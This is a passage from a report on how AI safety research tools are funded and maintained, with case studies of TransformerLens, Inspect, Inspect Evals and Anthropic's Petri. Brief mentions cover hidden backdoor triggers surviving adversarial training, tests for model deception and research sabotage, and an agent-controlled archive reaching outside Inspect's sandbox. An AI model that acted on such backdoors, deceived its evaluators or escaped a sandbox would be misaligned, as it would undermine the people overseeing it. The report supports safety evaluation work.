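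Many safety tools have no alternative funder, because a library that only safety researchers use fits few of the general programmes. Safety funders can reasonably worry that somebody else would have paid for a famous library, but that worry is weak for a specialised one. Specialised tools are also the ones safety funders can judge best.

Researchers also need to be able to reproduce old results. Suppose a model scored 20% on a test of hacking skills in 2024 and its successor scores 60% in 2026. If the evaluation framework's time limits changed in between, some of the 40-point difference may come from the software. To find out, researchers have to run both models in the same way, which is impossible if the old test no longer works. The funders' own questions depend on code that still runs months or years after its authors have finished with it. Open Philanthropy asks whether researchers can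 replicate an earlier finding that adversarial training (training a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave) fails to remove hidden triggers for bad behaviour. Coefficient Giving asks when improvements to a released model should lead evaluators to test it again.

Funders who want new organisations to support could also fund maintenance. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what American donors intend to give, and concludes that the field will soon lack good places to spend money. Maintenance is one of the few that is ready now, because the tools and their users already exist, and in many cases an experienced maintainer is already doing the work part-time. It could not absorb billions of dollars. Twenty full-time maintainers would cost $3 million a year, which is less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving spent on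 AI safety in 2025.

These replies show that the argument from saturation applies to less safety software than the funders' calls suggest, but they do not justify maintaining a library for an abandoned technique.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model changes the project's code, and automated tests decide whether the change solves the problem. AI companies used to quote their models' scores on it routinely, but in February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

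The first fault can't be repaired, because once a model has learned the answers, only new problems can measure its skill. That is a good reason to pay for new benchmarks. The second fault is an ordinary bug, and fixing it is corrective maintenance.

Both faults distort the scores, and they can hide each other. Suppose that 50 of the 500 problems have tests that reject every correct solution except the one in the original project. A perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score

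450 ÷ 500 = 90%.

A model scoring 88% would seem to have 12 points left to gain when it really had two, and a model could reach 95% only by reproducing solutions it had memorised. Without an audit, a funder could think the first model had plenty of room to improve and mistake the second for a breakthrough.

The software around the benchmark is still worth maintaining, because a replacement benchmark would also need software to give an agent a copy of each project, apply the agent's changes, run the tests and record the results. Auditing the 500 problems, at two hours each and $60 an hour, would cost $60,000. That is less than a third of the smallest grant in the 2025 evaluations call, so a team that wanted only to check and repair an existing benchmark of this size would have been asking for too little.

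## Stipends and small donations for maintainers of interpretability libraries

Funders that pay individuals can suit requests too small for Coefficient Giving. Several people who work on interpretability tools have received stipends from the Long-Term Future Fund or small grants through Manifund. The interpretability library TransformerLens has the fullest public record. It has had at least four main maintainers in four years.

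### How a stipend works

A stipend is a grant that covers one person's living costs during a stated period of work. The maintainer applies with a description of the work and a budget, and doesn't need a host organisation. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a manager compared the budget with what the applicant could earn for similar work in industry, then the fund's chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the amount. According to Bergal and colleagues, the usual rule of thumb was about 70% of industry pay, which was meant to let people leave industry without a huge sacrifice while deterring anyone looking for easy money.

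The fund generally expected full-time work, but it was not an employer and did not provide health insurance or an office. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and paperwork. On that view, a $90,000 stipend is worth the same as a salary of between

$90,000 ÷ 1.4 = $64,000 and $90,000 ÷ 1.2 = $75,000.

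It is also only 60% of the $150,000 assumed earlier as the cost of a full-time maintainer. Stipends are cheap for funders partly because maintainers pay costs that an employer would normally cover.

Stipends suit maintenance well because they pay for a maintainer's time, whereas Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund pays for finished tasks. A maintainer on a stipend can spend a week answering users' questions and still be paid.

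When a stipend ends, the maintainer has to apply again, possibly to a fund that has less money. The maintainer could then lose the income even after doing everything the first application promised. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because it was short of money. Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28% of its grants from earlier that year would not have met the new standard. In 2023 the fund also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the applications that had met it. The fund accepted 37% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and 19% over the next 11 months.

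### TransformerLens before it had a paid maintainer

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, which had a good internal tool called Garcon. In the TransformerLens README, Nanda recalls being "extremely frustrated" as an independent researcher because free software was good for using and training models but offered little for studying their internals. The public repository dates from August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects.

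Joseph Bloom later took over as maintainer of TransformerLens. In February 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had given him $50,000 for six months of research into the internal workings of models that choose actions, and he used the library for this kind of research. The grant description did not mention maintaining the library, so any maintenance he did while on the stipend would appear as research in the fund's records.

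At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience and not a researcher, to become the primary maintainer. Meyer's *TransformerLens 2.0* describes his first month, when he worked on the library part-time. He and the contributors dealt with every open pull request, many of which had waited a long time for a reply, and merged about 30 from around 20 people. The list of bug reports and requests was still full, with 78 open items in late May.

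Meyer also found that earlier versions had renamed parts of the library without warning, so code written for version 1.0 might not run on version 1.17. He promised that code written for version 2.0 would work with every later 2.x release. Keeping that promise takes continuous effort, because somebody has to check that each contributor's change doesn't break that code. Meyer wrote that he hoped to work on the library full-time for at least the next year.

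### The year-long stipend

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Meyer $50,000 for interpretability tools in August 2023, about eight months before he became TransformerLens' maintainer. Its second grant, the $90,000 year-long stipend, was explicitly for being the primary maintainer. The payments probably began after his first month in that role, since he was still part-time then and hoping to go full-time. His next public appeal for money came about a year later.

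The releases from this period include most of the kinds of maintenance described at the start of this report. Version 2.4.1 nearly halved the memory needed to load a model, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. Version 2.9.0 fixed models in the Bloom family (no relation to Joseph Bloom) that produced strange output under one setting, and version 2.9.1 handled a change in a dependency. Version 2.15.0 made the library work better with Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model. Releases also added features, such as the option to load only a model's first few layers.

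In a comment on Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* appeal, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The count gives a rough idea of how many people this work helped, though some of the repositories are surely inactive. The stipend cost $7,500 a month, so with users' time valued at $60 an hour, it paid for itself if it saved 125 people one hour a month each.

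### The bridge

Around mid-2025, Meyer asked for bridge funding on Manifund. He wanted $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian, a mentee who had been contributing for a year. He said that if donors met the full goal of $30,000, he could manage TransformerLens for the rest of 2025 "with no issue".

At the rate of the earlier stipend, $30,000 buys

$30,000 ÷ $7,500 = 4 months.

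Meyer, though, asked for $10,000 for two months, which works out to $60,000 a year, a third below the stipend.

Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and used his regranting budget to give $13,000, the exact amount budgeted for both developers for two months. Austin Chen, of Manifund, added a small donation. The $30,000 was a target, and the public comments and Nanda's giving record confirm only these two contributions.

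Later that year Meyer reported that full-time development had funding "through the end of the year", but did not say who had paid. The library's funding had first covered a year, then two months, then a few more months.

The bridge funding paid mostly for a redesign, called TransformerBridge, meant to make the library easier to maintain. Before the redesign, somebody had to rewrite each new family of models in the library's own format. The shared format let researchers run the same experiment on many models, but each rewrite took a lot of work and could differ slightly from the original. A researcher might then have drawn conclusions about a model that nobody else was using. TransformerBridge keeps the original code from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and uses an adapter to label the model's parts in a standard way. Contributors write one adapter per family instead of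 reimplementing the models.

Meyer expected a test version to take no more than two months. He released one later in 2025 that covered about 90% of the ways people used the old library. The finished version took until the following April, by which time the project had a different primary maintainer.

### Jonah Larson and coding agents

Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with Meyer in a previous job, started contributing in autumn 2025 and became the primary maintainer in February 2026. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) says only that Meyer needed to take a step back. The funding Meyer had announced ran out about a month before the change, but it is unclear whether that was the reason. Larson thanks Meyer for the design but names no funder for the work on 3.0, so it is unknown whether anyone pays Larson.

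TransformerLens 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026 with support for 48 model families and 9,000 models, up from about 200 models in version 2. By about September the library covered more than 140 families and 15,000 models, according to the project's *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*.

AI did much of this work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 co-authored the adapters in a single pull request that added more than 25 model families. A review of that code found two faults in a mode that reproduces the old library's calculations. One crashed GLM-family models, and the other gave slightly wrong results for StarCoder2 with no error message. The automated checks missed both because the tests that use this mode were switched off during the run. The second fault is more dangerous in an interpretability library because a researcher could have published the wrong numbers.

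Another contributor used Claude to write code for loading a certain kind of saved file, and revised it three times in response to Larson's reviews. The code had looked for the number of prompts under the wrong name, so it would have rejected genuine files. In both cases the agent reduced the work of writing the code, but the code still needed careful review before it was usable.

The redesign also created new maintenance work. Version 3.0 accepts the old names for parts of a model so that existing experiments keep running, but Larson warns that these aliases have "a real maintenance cost" and may be removed in version 4.0. The recommended way of loading models in version 3.0 also left out a few old options, including the one for loading only the first few layers, which Meyer had released two years earlier, in 2024.

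### Whether the stipend made the difference

| Period | Known funding | The project's record |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to March 2024 | None specifically for upkeep; $50,000 to Meyer for tools in August 2023 | Versions 1.x, with pull requests waiting for replies |
| April 2024 to about mid-2025 | $90,000 stipend for most of the period | About 30 pull requests merged in the first month; versions 2.0 to about 2.15 |
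| Mid-2025 to December 2025 | $13,000 from Nanda, a small donation from Chen and later funding from an unnamed source | Test version of 3.0 |
| February 2026 onwards | No named funder | Version 3.0; from 48 model families to over 140 |

The library clearly did well while Meyer was on the stipend. Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg / TransformerLens issue stats* shows that the project merged 140 pull requests in the year to July 2025. Issues took an average of about one month to close that year, compared with four months over the library's whole life, and pull requests took eight days, compared with 13.

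These averages exaggerate the improvement. They leave out issues that are still open, and an issue from the past year cannot have taken more than 12 months to close. A bug reported in September 2022 that Meyer closed in September 2024 would add 24 months to the lifetime total, though closing it was a sign of better maintenance. A bug reported in January 2025 and ignored until July would not count. The data are also incomplete, covering 480 issues and pull requests, while GitHub, which numbers both in one series, had reached 855 by February 2025.

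The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that the money made a difference. Meyer cleared the backlog of pull requests while working part-time, probably before the stipend started. The busiest period came after the last known funding had ended. Judging by the numbering, the project received roughly 26 new issues and pull requests a month between February 2025 and early 2026, and nearly 70 a month from then until about September. But a new maintainer, a new design and much better coding agents all arrived in those later months, so the rise doesn't show that funding was unnecessary.

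The best evidence that paid time matters may be the backlog that new maintainers found when they arrived. When Meyer took over in April 2024, many pull requests had long gone unanswered. Two years later, Larson's main goal for the month after the 3.0 release was to deal with the remaining open pull requests and any new bugs. Some of these had probably built up while Larson was finishing the release, but contributions seem to pile up when no one has enough time to review them.

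### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Two related projects have used the same sources of money. SAELens is a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders. TransformerLens briefly included code for using them, but Meyer removed it from version 2.0 and directed its users to SAELens. This made TransformerLens easier to maintain and gave SAELens' maintainers more code to maintain. Bloom and Chanin (2024) name themselves as the maintainers in *SAELens*.

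According to Manifund, Nanda gave $6,800 to SAELens and other Decode Research projects. That would pay one maintainer for about 27 days at $7,500 a month. This donation and the one for the TransformerLens bridge together make up about 3% of what Nanda has given through Manifund.

The website Neuronpedia also began with small sums. Johnny Lin started it as a game in which the public guessed what individual neurons in a small model responded to. Its first donation on Manifund was $2,500, and Lin had also received $25,000 from elsewhere. Lin was new to AI and wanted to work on the project full-time "for as long as possible". Researchers proved to be a better audience for the site than gamers. After Bloom contributed sparse autoencoders that filled about 295,000 pages of the site, Lin dropped the game and made Neuronpedia a research tool, according to Lin's updates on Manifund.

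The Long-Term Future Fund then paid for further work, and Lin began adding sparse autoencoders from other researchers and organisations. Lin has since closed the Manifund appeal because it no longer reflected the project's finances, but the closing note does not name the current donors.

Neuronpedia also builds on other groups' research. In 2026 it added support for a method from the research group OpenMOSS, which had extended Anthropic's technique for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, also describes a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab. These additions attract users and probably funders, but each one also has to be maintained. SAELens is a library, so people can keep using an old copy for a while after its maintainers stop, but Neuronpedia is a website and would go offline if nobody paid for its servers.

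Neuronpedia may still be easier to raise money for than TransformerLens, because a funder can see Neuronpedia's new features by opening the site. Much of Meyer's work on TransformerLens went into preventing problems, which is harder for a funder to see.

### Fast money and short horizons

Small grants can arrive quickly. One regrantor has decided on AI safety grants in under a week, and Manifund can send the money within three days of the decision. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days in 2022 and early 2023, but applicants to the last EOSS round waited at least seven and a half months. A maintainer who earns $7,500 a month and has no savings would need to borrow about $2,500 to replace that income during a ten-day wait, and over $56,000 during a wait of seven and a half months.

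Overhead is also low. Lin withdrew all $2,500 of Neuronpedia's first donation, whereas NumFOCUS's standard fee would have been $326. Another donor presumably covered Manifund's running costs.

The donors can also be unusually well informed. Nanda had often heard complaints about the problem that TransformerBridge was meant to solve, and could judge the plan without a panel of reviewers. Nanda also disclosed a conflict of interest, having created the library and having projects that would benefit from the work. The conflict seems minor, since Nanda would not gain financially and hundreds of other projects use the library. But a maintainer whose users include no one with a regranting budget would find it much harder to get funded. The maintainers also found each other through personal contacts, as Bloom knew Meyer and Meyer knew Larson.

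Dependence on one or two people is harder to excuse. Meyer wrote 145 of the 317 pull requests that Ecosyste.ms had recorded by July 2025, and Fabian wrote 29, so more than half came from two people who were both relying on the same $13,000 that summer. If Meyer had fallen ill, an employer could have assigned a colleague to the library, but a stipend goes to one person, so nobody would have had a duty to step in.

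TransformerLens has survived three changes of maintainer, so this weakness doesn't always end a project. The repeated gaps in funding may do more damage, because a good engineer can usually find a permanent job. EA Funds acknowledges that applicants who cannot get money in time may have to choose a safer option. The fund that paid Meyer has now closed, and its successor prefers new projects.

Funders could shorten the gaps by deciding on renewals earlier. If they decided nine months into a year-long stipend, a maintainer who was turned down would have three months to find other money or train a successor. Funders would not have to pay more to do this.

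## Institutions that maintain evaluation frameworks and benchmark collections

An institution that needs a tool for its own work can treat upkeep as an ordinary running cost, unlike a funder that has to approve each new stipend. The clearest example in AI safety is Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. The institute runs many of its tests of advanced models on Inspect, so a serious fault would delay its work.

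### Who writes Inspect

JJ Allaire, founder of the software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at UK AISI, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025). OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) says Inspect is meant to be shared infrastructure for governments, researchers, safety organisations and AI companies. The institute released the code in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so British taxpayers pay its staff. The share of its budget that goes to Inspect is unknown.

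Other organisations contribute their employees' time. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors to Inspect by June 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, built its own testing platform on Inspect and sends changes back to Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its internal framework after a three-month trial of Inspect because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build.

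Inspect needs constant upkeep. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 versions for October 2026, the last with three new features and 16 bug fixes. Some of that month's work was adaptive maintenance forced by changes at AI companies. For example, Perplexity moved a service to a new interface, and Inspect's requests to it failed until developers rewrote them. Developers also had to add support for new models such as Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

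Other repairs protected the accuracy of the results. Inspect simplifies answers before comparing them, and two of its scoring functions gave full marks whenever simplifying the correct answer left it empty. The error didn't cause a crash, so a researcher would have seen only a slightly better score. The developers also had to defend Inspect against attacks from the models it tests, a problem few other research libraries have. One October fix stopped Inspect from using the computer outside the sandbox to unpack archives that an agent could control.

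Part of this work now happens outside government. By June 2026 Allaire was at Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit he had founded. The AI company Anthropic counts Inspect among Meridian's tools, but UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), a package record from May, still lists the institute as author. The division of work is clearer for extensions. UK AISI's list of them attributes Scout, which analyses records of tests, and Viz, which charts the results, to Meridian, and three of the sandboxes to the institute. It is unclear who funds Meridian or how many of Inspect's main developers it employs.

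### Who pays to maintain Inspect Evals

Most of the benchmarks that run on Inspect are in a separate collection, Inspect Evals. The institute launched it in November 2024 with the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*). Since January 2025 the institute has paid Arcadia under contract to manage the collection, and Arcadia's engineers work remotely as contractors.

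According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), the government institute funded the collection's development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of volunteers who add benchmarks.

In autumn 2025 the arrangement ran short of money, and Arcadia Impact appealed to donors on Manifund. Its appeal, *Inspect Evals*, gives an unusually detailed account of what benchmark upkeep costs. By then Arcadia had delivered about £110,000 of work and had paid some contractors from its own funds. (Open Philanthropy separately granted Arcadia £1,256,600, more than 11 times as much, for an office, effective altruism groups and AI safety community building in London.) Arcadia asked the institute to pay for 3.0 full-time posts instead of 1.5, but the new contract, £53,000 for September to November, covered 1.2.

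Arcadia gave two reasons: budget constraints and a new requirement to take 20% value-added tax out of the contract's total. If the total had otherwise stayed the same, the tax alone would have reduced the team to

1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25 posts.

A tax rule can therefore explain nearly all of the fall from 1.5 posts, though not the refusal to pay for three.

The team had promised contributors a first response to each pull request and a response to each bug report within three days. Past data suggested that meeting these deadlines more than 80% of the time took at least 68 hours of engineering, apparently per week. The contract left fewer than 45 hours. Without more money, Arcadia would have had to cut either its managers' or its engineers' time, and it warned that cutting engineers' time would nearly stop most reviews and bug fixes.

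The $50,000 appeal was meant to raise the three-month budget to £90,000 and pay for about three posts. That works out to £120,000 per post per year, or roughly $162,000 at the exchange rate implied by the appeal. This is a little above the $150,000 assumed throughout this report.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, offered $10,000 from a regranting budget. Neel Nanda then covered the rest of the target with a donation that Manifund records as $19,703, so other donors must have supplied about $20,300. Nanda had first-hand knowledge of TransformerLens, but he said that evaluations were not his area of expertise and relied partly on users' endorsements. Both regrantors thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested funding of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

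The institute's own staff were among those endorsing the collection, and one called it "core to the work I do". Arcadia collected these statements to raise money, so they are likely to be favourable. But six staff at the institute and two at its American counterpart, CAISI, had also answered a request for feedback. The feedback revealed crashes, badly configured tools and errors that gave no warning. Some users ran their own checks because they did not trust the code. The cost of the contract does not include the salaries that paid for this duplicated work.

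CAISI also based its version of Cybench, the computer-security benchmark, on the copy in Inspect Evals. Sharing saves both governments work, but a mistake in the shared code could distort both sets of tests. Abbas and colleagues warn that central collections can become single points of failure.

The project survived the shortage. Jay Bailey, hired as technical lead that autumn, later wrote in a forum comment that Arcadia was still under contract to the institute but was restructuring. The collection had more than 90 evaluations in September 2025, and the institute counted over 200 in June 2026. Some of that growth may reflect a change in what is counted, since the project's rules refer to more than 200 "tasks" and one benchmark can contain several tasks. It is unclear who has paid for the work since the bridge money ran out.

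### Porting a benchmark and checking its scores

Researchers usually publish a benchmark with code that worked for their own paper. Porting the benchmark means rewriting that code to run on Inspect. The maintainers favour benchmarks that come from a credible source, still challenge the best models and have published scores to compare against.

Volunteers do much of the porting. They work for five weeks in groups of five to ten engineers, each under one project manager. A volunteer first writes a plan covering what the benchmark tests, how it scores answers and how to verify the port. The manager and another volunteer review the plan before coding starts. Volunteers then check each other's code on part of the data and submit it to the maintainers.

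The main check is to run a leading model on the new version and see whether its score is within 5% of the original. Larger gaps are fairly common, because papers often leave out details such as the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. Somebody then has to find out whether the new version is wrong or the paper was incomplete. Tests of agents also need a person to read the logs. If an agent has to download a file but the sandbox blocks the download, it will score zero however capable it is.

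Checking costs money too, since every run uses a paid model. Contributors are supposed to test the whole benchmark where they can, but often limit themselves to $100 or to 10–20% of the data. An invented example shows how little $100 can prove. Suppose that each question costs $2 to run, so the contributor can afford 50 questions from a large benchmark, and that the published score is 60%. The standard error, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves the result, is

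√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) = 0.069,

or about seven percentage points. If the 5% limit means five points, a perfect port would fail the check nearly half the time, and a faulty one could easily pass. Reducing false alarms to one in 20 would take about 370 questions and $740.

Asking each question several times helps only up to a point, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not the variation due to which questions were sampled. Abbas and colleagues run 100 questions ten times each and compare the two sources of variation to find where repetition stops being worthwhile.

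This work is ongoing. Engineers have to repeat the manual tests whenever a benchmark's code changes, so the maintainers want to automate them. Changes in other software can also break benchmarks, and some stopped working entirely when Hugging Face moved to version 4.0.0 of its software. Arcadia was also worried about updates that leave a benchmark running but change its behaviour without anyone noticing.

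### A repair to MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests whether AI agents can do machine-learning engineering by entering them in old competitions from the website Kaggle. One competition, on detecting right whales from their calls, was unavailable in February 2026. The maintainers of Inspect Evals had no control over the original competition, and on 19 February they changed the code to skip it, according to Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*.

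Skipping a competition lets the others run, but it can change the score. Suppose a model succeeds in 11 of 22 competitions and fails the one about whales. Skipping that one raises the model's score from 50% (11 ÷ 22) to 52.4% (11 ÷ 21), although the model is no better.

A week later the maintainers raised the time limit to six minutes per sample, let users set the processing power and memory, and made the software download data only when needed. A researcher who tested one model before the change and a newer one afterwards could mistake a higher score caused by the extra time for progress in AI.

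To prevent this, the maintainers label each version of a benchmark with a number and a letter. Under the rules in Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change could affect scores, and the letter advances when users have to start the test differently. The update that skipped the whale competition was version 3-A, and the one with the longer time limit was 4-B. Users can tell from the different numbers that results from the two may not be comparable.

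A researcher who still wants to compare the models can run the older model on the new version or the newer model on the old one. The project's documentation illustrates the first option with example scores of 90.9% for GPT-4o on the old version and 95.5% for GPT-5 on the new one. Running GPT-4o on the new version gives 92.0%, which reduces the gap from 4.6 points to 3.5. Each score has a standard error of four to six points, so even the larger gap could be due to chance.

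Either option means paying for more model runs, which can be expensive when evaluating agents. Skipping the whale competition took only a few lines of code, but making old and new results comparable could cost far more.

### EleutherAI's harness and Anthropic's Petri

EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and studies open language models, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness with staff and volunteers. Like Inspect, the harness is under the MIT licence. EleutherAI needs to test models for its own research, but no government requires it to.

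The notes for version 0.4.1, in EleutherAI's *Releases*, describe a typical fault. The previous version sometimes cut off a model's output too early, so a model that worked through a sum and gave the answer in its last line could be marked wrong. The same notes credit outside contributors with adding support for more ways of running models, and one of them with helping to automate releases. If EleutherAI withdrew, these contributors could legally carry on with a copy, but they would also have to take over reviewing everyone else's changes, the work volunteers are least likely to do for long.

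The AI company Anthropic developed Petri in a fellowship programme and released it in October 2025. In Petri, an auditor model puts the model under test through simulated situations, and a judge model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

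Anthropic transferred development of Petri to Meridian Labs to make it more credible, since other companies and governments may doubt a test that is run by one of the companies being tested. Petri is now more independent, but its maintenance depends on a non-profit whose funders are unclear. If AI companies pay most of Meridian's costs, some of the doubt about Petri's independence will return.

Development has continued since the move. Release notes from Meridian Labs show that Petri 3 replaced several parts of the old interface, so users may need to rewrite their scripts. Petri also depends on Inspect, and one release requires a version of Inspect released on 23 April 2026.

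| Tool | Licence | Who pays for upkeep | If that body withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | MIT | The UK government and the employers of outside contributors | METR or another heavy user could continue it, but nobody would have to |
| Inspect Evals | MIT | The UK government, with donors filling a gap in late 2025 | Most reviews and repairs could stop within months |
| EleutherAI's harness | MIT | EleutherAI, with unpaid help | Volunteers could continue a copy |
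| Petri | Open source | Meridian Labs, with unclear funding | Anthropic could resume work on a tool it still uses |

### How secure an institution's support is

The UK institute's emphasis changed in February 2025, when the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Inspect's developers released 17 versions in the three months before the change and 33 in the three months after it. Version counts are a crude measure, since one version may contain a single fix and another 16, but work on Inspect didn't stall. This was only a mild test of the institute's support for Inspect, because it still had to evaluate models under its new name. If a future government ended that work, the institute would lose its reason to maintain Inspect.

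Budget pressure did more damage, but only to the benchmarks. Inspect Evals was short of engineers between September and November 2025, while Inspect had 25 new releases. The institute relied on both, so need alone can't explain the difference. The form of employment is a more likely reason, because cutting staff is slow and difficult for a government body, whereas a three-month contract comes up for renewal four times a year.

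By that measure, Arcadia's engineers had less security than Bryce Meyer, whose stipend for maintaining TransformerLens lasted a year. But they had more money. Even the reduced contract was worth about $24,000 a month, compared with $6,500 a month for TransformerLens under Nanda's bridge grant. Three full-time posts for Inspect Evals would cost about £360,000 a year, or 2.4% of the £15 million or more that the institute has for research grants. That money is for other purposes, but the comparison suggests that the institute could afford to fund the collection's upkeep a year at a time if it chose to.

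A change of strategy can end an institution's support for a tool even when the need for it remains, because the institution will keep a particular tool only while it is the best way to do the job. After Apollo Research tried Inspect, it still had to evaluate models but no longer had to maintain its own framework to do so. Dropping the framework was probably a good decision, since two teams had been solving the same problems, but anyone outside Apollo who had built on it would have had to move too.

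Moving tools to a shared non-profit makes them less dependent on the plans of any one laboratory or government, but it concentrates the risk in the non-profit. Meridian Labs now has Petri, Scout and Viz, and the creator of Inspect works there. If it ran out of money, the UK institute and Anthropic would both have to find engineers to maintain tools they use to test new models. Both could afford to and would have a strong reason to do so. A university group that uses the same tools would have to hope that their repairs also met its needs.
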